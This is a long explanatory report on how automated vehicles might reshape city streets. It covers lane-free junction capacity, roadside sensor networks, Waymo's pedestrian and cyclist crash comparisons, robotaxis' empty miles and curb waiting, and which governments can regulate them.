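If every vehicle were automated, a city could remove lanes and let cars position themselves anywhere across the roadway. In *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure*, Malcolm and Bogenberger (2026) assume an ordinary lane 3.2 metres wide, an average car 1.87 metres wide and gaps of 10 centimetres between cars side by side. Three average cars would then need about 5.9 metres, less than the 6.4 metres taken up by two ordinary lanes.

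They also simulated four-way junctions with a speed limit of 30 km/h and no traffic lights. Each arriving car sends a request to a controller, which plans a path and time for it that avoid every other car. With one control method, a street 6 metres wide handled about as much traffic as an ordinary three-lane street with signals, which is 9.6 metres wide. That makes the street 38 percent narrower. The other method needed just over 7 metres, which is about 25 percent narrower.

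The simulations included no pedestrians or cyclists. In practice, Malcolm and Bogenberger would keep a signal with two phases, one for cars from every direction and one for everyone else, whereas an ordinary signal can let people walk alongside cars going the same way. Vehicle capacity then falls in proportion to the time cars lose. If pedestrians and cyclists get 30 seconds of a 90-second cycle, cars keep two-thirds of the capacity, so much of the saving in width could disappear. Under the formula for fixed signals, pedestrians who could start crossing at any point in those 30 seconds would wait a reasonable 20 seconds on average.

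Pedestrians would find it much harder to cross between junctions. One of the control methods lets cars use the left side of the street when that is quicker, so someone stepping off the curb could not know which direction the nearest car would come from. Cyclists could not safely share a roadway where cars pass 10 centimetres apart, so the plan gives them separate paths. It segregates road users more completely than the other proposals do. But the roadway would also be narrower, and a pedestrian walking at 3.5 feet per second would cross its 6 metres in 5.6 seconds, compared with 9 for the three-lane street. A city could give the spare width to sidewalks, cycle paths or trees, as Malcolm and Bogenberger suggest, or it could keep the old width and let in more cars.

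### Equip the road or equip the car

China's government has chosen to equip roads as well as cars. In 2024 it named 20 cities and groups of cities for trials of what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration. Cameras, radar or lidar at junctions monitor traffic, and a shared computing platform combines their data and sends it to vehicles. Beijing planned to equip about 6,050 junctions for some 9.9 billion yuan, or about 1.6 million each.

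A sensor on a pole can detect what a bus hides from a car, and its cost can be spread across all the cars equipped to use it. It can also help the city time traffic signals. But a car that depends on these sensors must stop or slow down where there are none, or where one has failed. Chinese robotaxi companies still put full sets of sensors on their cars, which also lets the cars operate abroad, outside China's roadside network.

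American robotaxi companies rely on the car and their own maps, which costs more per vehicle but does not require thousands of poles. The federal government has focused on information about the road. In February 2026, U.S. DOT asked for comments on the research needed to apply digital infrastructure "at scale" (U.S. DOT, 2026). By June, ten states had joined its Connected Corridors initiative, which began with data on closed lanes, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOT's Vision for AI-Powered Digital Corridors for Interstate Travel* (2026).

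In November the department offered $20 million through a programme called Great American Digital Corridors. FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026) lists work zones, freight bottlenecks, congestion and emergency response among the programme's priorities, and reports that states do not have to contribute money. The Federal Highway Administration's Federal Register notice 2026-21237 concerns the information the agency will collect for the programme. The notice is open for comment until December 15, according to a summary accompanying PolicyRisk's *Michigan Highway Builds VIP Lanes Just for Self-Driving Cars!* (2025).

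The Digital Corridors programme is mainly about sharing data between states. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *USDOT offers up to $20 million to improve highway alerts*, points out that a closure can affect truck drivers before they reach the state line. A related multistate study, the Transportation Pooled Fund's *Connected Corridors Advancement Initiative*, aims to prepare roads for connected and automated vehicles, but it also plans to do this by making states' data compatible. At up to $20 million for the whole country, the Digital Corridors programme is far smaller than Beijing's plan.

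### Fitting the world to the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "enveloping" for shaping surroundings to suit a machine's limits. In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. Floridi's everyday example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which a simple machine could wash plates, instead of a robot that could stand at a sink and wash them as people do. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he argues that AI often succeeds because people have adapted its surroundings to suit machines with little understanding.

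RCA's buried cable and the magnets near San Diego fit this description well. Shimomura, Nambata and colleagues, some of them at Honda's research company, propose a milder version in *OD-RASE* (2026). They argue that engineers usually improve dangerous roads only after crashes, and that AVs need improvements earlier. Their system examines a picture of a road and suggests changes from a list of ten. On one set of driving images, one version of the system suggested about 75 percent of the improvements in the reference answers, and about 83 percent of its suggestions were in those answers.

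Those figures measure agreement with reference answers that another AI model wrote and the researchers filtered using expert knowledge, not whether the changes would prevent crashes. Shimomura and colleagues drew that knowledge from more than 390 cases in conventional road improvement, which they say focuses on human drivers, so much of what their system recommends for AVs may just be good road design in general.

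The main reply to Floridi is that better sensing removes the need for an envelope. Suppose a camera misses a 4-inch line 2 percent of the time and a 6-inch line 1 percent of the time. Widening the line then prevents one miss per 100 attempts to detect it. If better software cuts both rates by 90 percent, the same widening prevents only one miss per 1,000 attempts. Self-driving cars operating on unaltered streets are strong evidence for this reply.

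Floridi could answer that a detailed map and a limited operating domain are envelopes too. He would be partly right, since a company that keeps its cars out of snow has chosen surroundings to suit them. But the company pays for that kind of envelope, and people on the street don't have to change anything. If the term covers every kind of help, it no longer helps explain why cities would rebuild anything.

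A car's sensors can't detect a lane closure ten miles ahead or measure how long it will be until a light changes. Messages that send cars this information should remain useful as sensors improve, while wide lines and extra reflectors become less important.

### What would be hard to undo

Paint wears out, so a city that no longer wanted 6-inch lines could easily go back to 4 inches at the next repainting. A white signal phase would take longer to introduce but could be simple to abandon, since the other three colours would still be there.

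Road geometry lasts longer than road markings. Part 5 does not cover it, but MD CAV Working Group mentions research to inform the next edition of the national guide to the geometric design of highways and streets. If that guide set curves or junction layouts to suit driving systems, cities would keep them for decades after the systems had improved.

A city could become locked into a roadside sensor network if cars came to depend on it. As long as vehicles carry their own sensors, the city can switch off its roadside poles and lose only the money it spent on them. If manufacturers start leaving sensors off to make cars cheaper, the city will have to keep the poles running or leave the owners of those cars stranded. China's programme has not reached that point, because its robotaxis can drive without roadside help. Regulators could prevent this dependence by requiring every car to handle a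 network failure safely.

Lane-free streets would be the hardest to reverse. Once a city had moved the curbs in and planted trees on the spare ground, going back to human drivers would mean either accepting less traffic than the wider road had carried or digging up the trees to widen it again.

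## Robotaxis on ordinary streets and the dispute over who must adapt, 2018 to 2026

Waymo's robotaxis drive among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, with no lanes or signals of their own. In September 2026 the company began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

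California publishes the best figures on robotaxi use. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* shows AV trips in the city rising from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024. By September 2026, Waymo was giving about 357,000 rides a week across the state, about 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

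The fleets are still small for the areas they cover. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 robotaxis around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The San Francisco fleet serves at least 330 square miles, or about four robotaxis per square mile. At that density, robotaxis make up far less than the 38 percent of traffic at which a reserved lane began to add capacity in the three-lane example.

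There is no good evidence that any of these cities rebuilt a street or reserved a lane for robotaxis. The clearest concession is a rule change in San Francisco, which had closed much of Market Street to private cars in 2020. Mayor Daniel Lurie let Waymo use the street in 2025, and a photograph in Streetsblog SF's *Op-Ed* (2026) shows AVs there. A later mayor could reverse this cheaply, but it returned some cars to a street the city had removed them from.

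### Are pedestrians and cyclists safer?

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. It compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers over about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. AV companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the AV crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower overall, 76 percent lower in Phoenix and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

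Most of those crashes involved only vehicles, so the total is a poor measure of the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and counts injury crashes, regardless of fault.

| | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, Teoh and colleagues | 1 | about 4 | 76% lower |
| Cyclists, Teoh and colleagues | 3 | about 2.5 | 19% higher |
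| Pedestrians, Waymo | 7 | 93 | 93% lower |
| Cyclists, Waymo | 9 | 65 | 86% lower |

The independent study included too few of these crashes to be conclusive. Its range of uncertainty runs from 97 percent lower to 69 percent higher for pedestrians, and from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high for cyclists.

Waymo has driven enough miles for a comparison, but its result depends on how it estimates how often human drivers would have crashed. Its figures imply 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles for human drivers, against 0.08 in the independent study. Waymo makes two reasonable adjustments to the human figure. It adds an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the figure by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a car downtown meets far more pedestrians than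 a car in a suburb.

A harsher test applies the independent study's human crash rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists. Waymo had 7 with pedestrians, about 70 percent fewer, and 9 with cyclists, about a third fewer, but the difference for cyclists could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the human rates include some crashes without injuries. It suggests that the evidence of a benefit for pedestrians is fairly robust, while the evidence for cyclists depends much more on Waymo's adjustments.

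The closest measure of passenger safety is how often an airbag deploys in the car itself. Waymo reports 0.05 deployments per million miles for its cars, about 95 percent lower than the 1.06 for human drivers. Injury totals are less useful here because about half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside.

These rates apply only to Waymo, since other companies publish few or no mileage figures. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compared the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes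 than of human drivers' crashes. But the mix of crash types can't show whether AVs crash less often, and Jang gives no separate results for pedestrians.

### Is the average driver a high enough standard?

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that robotaxis crash less than human drivers but objects to using human drivers as the standard. It cites transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders, and argues that a city would save more lives by investing in transit. By contrast, GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect AVs to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

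Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary car, but it is less suitable as a standard for allowing a new vehicle on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a stricter standard, requiring AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

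Empty running also reduces the benefit of each trip. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider. Each mile with a rider therefore took about 1.9 miles of driving. If the crash rate per mile is 68 percent lower, the rate per mile of useful travel is:

1.92 × 0.32 = 0.61

That is 39 percent lower than for someone who drives the same distance in their own car without any extra driving. The improvement is still large, but it disappears if the robotaxi replaces a bus ride or a walk, because the trip then adds a car to the road.

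A city can also slow every vehicle down. With the reactions and brakes assumed earlier, a car needs less than a third as much distance to stop from 20 miles per hour as from 40. This is a reason to lower speeds with or without robotaxis, but robotaxis could make it easier. *The Urbanist Case for Autonomous*, a post on the blog apperceptive, describes drivers who accelerate hard between speed bumps and resist such measures politically. A city could require a robotaxi fleet to keep to the limit without building a bump every 50 metres. The fleet's owner might still lobby against the limit, because slower trips mean fewer fares per car.

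### Where a robotaxi goes between rides

If AVs kept moving instead of parking, they would free the space that parked cars take up, as people have long hoped, but they would take up space on the roadway. An essay in the California Planning & Development Report suggests that AVs would need less parking because they would always be on the move, and that cities could turn parking spaces into places to pick up and drop off passengers.

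California data already show how much empty driving this causes. Hubbard reports that Waymo's total miles there rose 18 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while rides fell 3 percent, with about 85 percent of the extra miles driven empty. Part of the increase may be temporary. The fleet may have grown ahead of demand, cars may have been preparing for new areas, and Waymo was only gradually returning to freeways after a pause of more than two months. The longer trend is better. Streetsblog SF's *Why Robot Driverless Taxis Spend as Much Time Without Passengers* (2026) reports that the average time between passengers has fallen from 28 minutes in 2023 to 18, and that ordinary ride-hailing has a similar share of empty miles.

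Arielle Fleisher, a policy manager at Waymo, wants cities to issue permits for robotaxis to wait at the curb, much as taxis wait at stands. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Fleisher says the company already prefers off-street lots and allows itself only one waiting car on each side of a block. She argues that curb space is short because of policy rather than physical limits.

Fleisher's main evidence is *Staging at the Curb*, a simulation by researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University. They modelled 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. When the cars could not wait at the curb, the software sent idle ones on short trips around areas of predicted demand. The fleet then drove 564,650 kilometres a day, or about 332 per car. This was nearly 60 percent more than when cars could wait, as co-author Michael Hyland explains in an interview in Hubbard's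 *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (2026).

If a ban raises travel by 60 percent, lifting it cuts travel by 37 percent, from about 565,000 kilometres to 353,000. Hubbard, however, introduces the result as a reduction of nearly 60 percent. Fleisher's claim that waiting cut *empty* miles by more than 60 percent could still be right, because the 212,000 kilometres saved are over 60 percent of the empty travel as long as passengers' trips average at least 3.1 kilometres.

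A partial ban that kept robotaxis from waiting in residential areas and at metered spaces added only 5.4 percent to empty travel, according to Autofleet, which makes the simulation software. So a city could protect the spaces that residents and shoppers use most without causing much extra traffic. The researchers didn't model congestion, so the study doesn't show how much the empty travel would delay other people.

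Waymo proposed the study and helped design the experiments, though Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and did not rerun any scenarios with Waymo's input. While the researchers were writing the report, Waymo objected mainly to any suggestion that it had given them data. Autofleet says Waymo did supply data, but Hyland denies this and says the parking and trip data came from two other companies. Hyland also concedes that the direction of the result was obvious beforehand, so the size of the effect is what calls for caution.

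Chris Kucera, a transport campaigner, replied to Fleisher in Streetsblog SF. San Francisco does not ban waiting at the curb, so in Kucera's view the study compares today's rules with a policy nobody has adopted. He argues that a company should pay to use scarce public space, and that a modest fee would probably cost it less than having its cars drive around empty. He also wants to limit the number of robotaxis.

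Fleisher cites a finding that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco park for an average of 10 minutes between hails. If each of the 68,000 simulated trips led to a wait that long, an average of about 470 cars would be waiting at once, filling roughly 1.8 miles of curb at 20 feet each. That is little for a whole city but a lot for the few busy districts where most rides begin, which is a good reason to charge more there.

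Nobody knows how much robotaxis will increase traffic overall. Streetsblog SF's *Study* (2026) reports on a review of 26 papers that together predicted about 6 percent more vehicle miles if AVs became widespread. Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage the Curb* (2026) presents what appears to be the same figure as if it had been measured, but the review covered only predictions.

### Bicycle lanes and sidewalks

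When parked cars fill the curb, a robotaxi may stop in a bicycle lane or a traffic lane to let people in and out. Streetsblog USA lists parking in bicycle lanes and blocking emergency vehicles among recent problems with Waymos, and the writer in the California Planning & Development Report was picked up in a red zone, where stopping is illegal, on a busy two-lane street. Neither gives a count, so it isn't clear whether robotaxis stop in such places more often than human taxi drivers do.

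Even if robotaxis stop in bicycle lanes at an ordinary rate, they endanger cyclists, who have to swerve into traffic to get around them. A crash study would miss this harm if the robotaxi was parked and another vehicle hit the cyclist. A city can turn parking spaces into loading zones, or put a curb between the bicycle lane and the roadway. A curb would further separate cyclists from cars, though mainly for the cyclists' benefit, and it would keep out delivery vans and human drivers too.

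Delivery robots, unlike robotaxis, compete with pedestrians for space on the sidewalk. In December 2017, San Francisco limited companies to three robots each and nine citywide, restricted them to areas with few pedestrians and required a person to stay nearby. Toronto's council voted in 2021 to ban them from sidewalks and bicycle lanes. A 2020 Pennsylvania law instead gives the robots the rights of pedestrians and lets them travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas, about five times the walking speed that engineers plan for. These rules matter because earlier changes to streets moved people on foot to the sidewalk, and they have nowhere else to go if robots take space there.

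### What people want from robotaxis

Norton's *Autonorama* (2021) treats AVs as the latest in a series of promises about perfect driving that began with Futurama in 1939. Norton argues that these promises kept people waiting for a technical solution to problems that cars had caused, and justified more spending on driving in the meantime. Norton prefers walking, cycling and transit, which already work. Hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides a week weaken the claim that the promised cars never arrive, but not the rest of Norton's argument, because people may still need a car to get anywhere in a city full of well-driven cars.

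Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objects to the word "autonomous". In *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) and later work with Chris Tennant, Stilgoe argues that these cars depend on maps, rules, maintained roads and other people's behaviour, and that companies hide this when they present the car as a driver that needs no help. California's data support part of the argument. Waymo's staff helped its cars remotely 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. But Waymo pays for that help itself, and the cars' dependence could change streets only where somebody else has to pay for what they need.

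NACTO, the association of city transport officials, wants cities to set the terms for autonomous vehicles early. Besides the low speeds and free crossing described earlier, its *Blueprint for Autonomous Urbanism*, revised in 2019, recommends giving priority to transit and charging vehicles for using roads and curbs. Fleisher accepts much of this in principle. She welcomes a street redesign in Oakland that favours walking and cycling, praises New York's congestion charge and supports clear rules for managing curbs. She doesn't ask for fences, reserved lanes or stricter rules for pedestrians.

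Fleisher says the question is how many empty miles people will accept in return for the benefits of autonomous vehicles (AVs). Kucera compares that question to an ultimatum because it leaves out the option of having fewer AVs.

### Who can make the rules

San Francisco could not choose that option by itself. SFCTA says the city has no role in permitting AV passenger services, and Kucera explains that two state agencies decide how many robotaxis may operate, where and when. After what he calls a Waymo "meltdown" on July 4, 2026, Mayor Lurie asked the state for tighter restrictions. Hubbard reports that in mid-August one of those agencies approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties.

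Other states restrict cities more directly. Texas has barred its cities from regulating AVs since 2017. In Oregon, Portland's transportation officials want strong local rules before robotaxis arrive, according to BikePortland's *Robotaxis will need to jump through these hoops* (2026). The federal government regulates the vehicle itself and requires companies to report crashes. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop states from setting their own standards for AV design and performance, but the Senate never passed it.

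European governments allow more local control. The European Union's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles let member states regulate how those vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. In Britain, a company generally needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority to run a taxi-like service with AVs, which gives a city a veto that San Francisco lacks.

American cities still control most of their curbs, lanes and crossings. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, created an Office of Curb Management in 2026. A city that cannot limit robotaxis can still charge for curb use, protect a bicycle lane or narrow a roadway, as long as it does so for all vehicles. A company may be able to get a state's permission to operate without persuading any city, but it would need a city's help to rebuild most local streets. This makes the rebuilding of streets, one part of the old pattern,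 less likely to recur.

### Today's companies and motordom

Waymo has far more money than the car clubs and dealers of the 1920s had. It raised $16 billion in early 2026 to run and expand its business, whereas the campaign against Cincinnati's speed governors spent about $7,400. The $16 billion does not show how much Waymo spends on lobbying.

Motordom was better organised locally than robotaxi companies are, with dealers and club members in almost every city. In Cincinnati it also recruited doctors, trade unions and the Chamber of Commerce. A driver who had bought a car in 1923 had a more lasting reason to defend the roadway than a robotaxi rider, who can use the service without owning anything that depends on it.

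The 1920s motor lobby and today's AV companies have both used research to support their case. The Los Angeles Traffic Commission hired a Harvard doctoral student to write its ordinance, and Waymo approached university researchers about the curb. Crash reports are a closer parallel. In 1924 the carmakers' news service collected accounts of accidents and told newspapers who was to blame. AV companies now write the descriptions of their own crashes, and these can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the AV had struck the other vehicle, but when Jang had an AI model read the descriptions, it recognised only 7 of these crashes. Jang could check the descriptions, as newspaper readers in 1924 could not, because federal rules also require companies to record the points of contact separately and anybody can download those records.

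Motordom and Waymo differ most in their aims. Motordom openly wanted pedestrians to give up the roadway, while Waymo in 2026 is asking for places where its cars can wait, mainly in space now used by parked cars. A city could grant these spaces through yearly permits whose price rises with demand. If it instead made the spaces permanent and Waymo planned its fleet around them, each added robotaxi would make them harder to take back.
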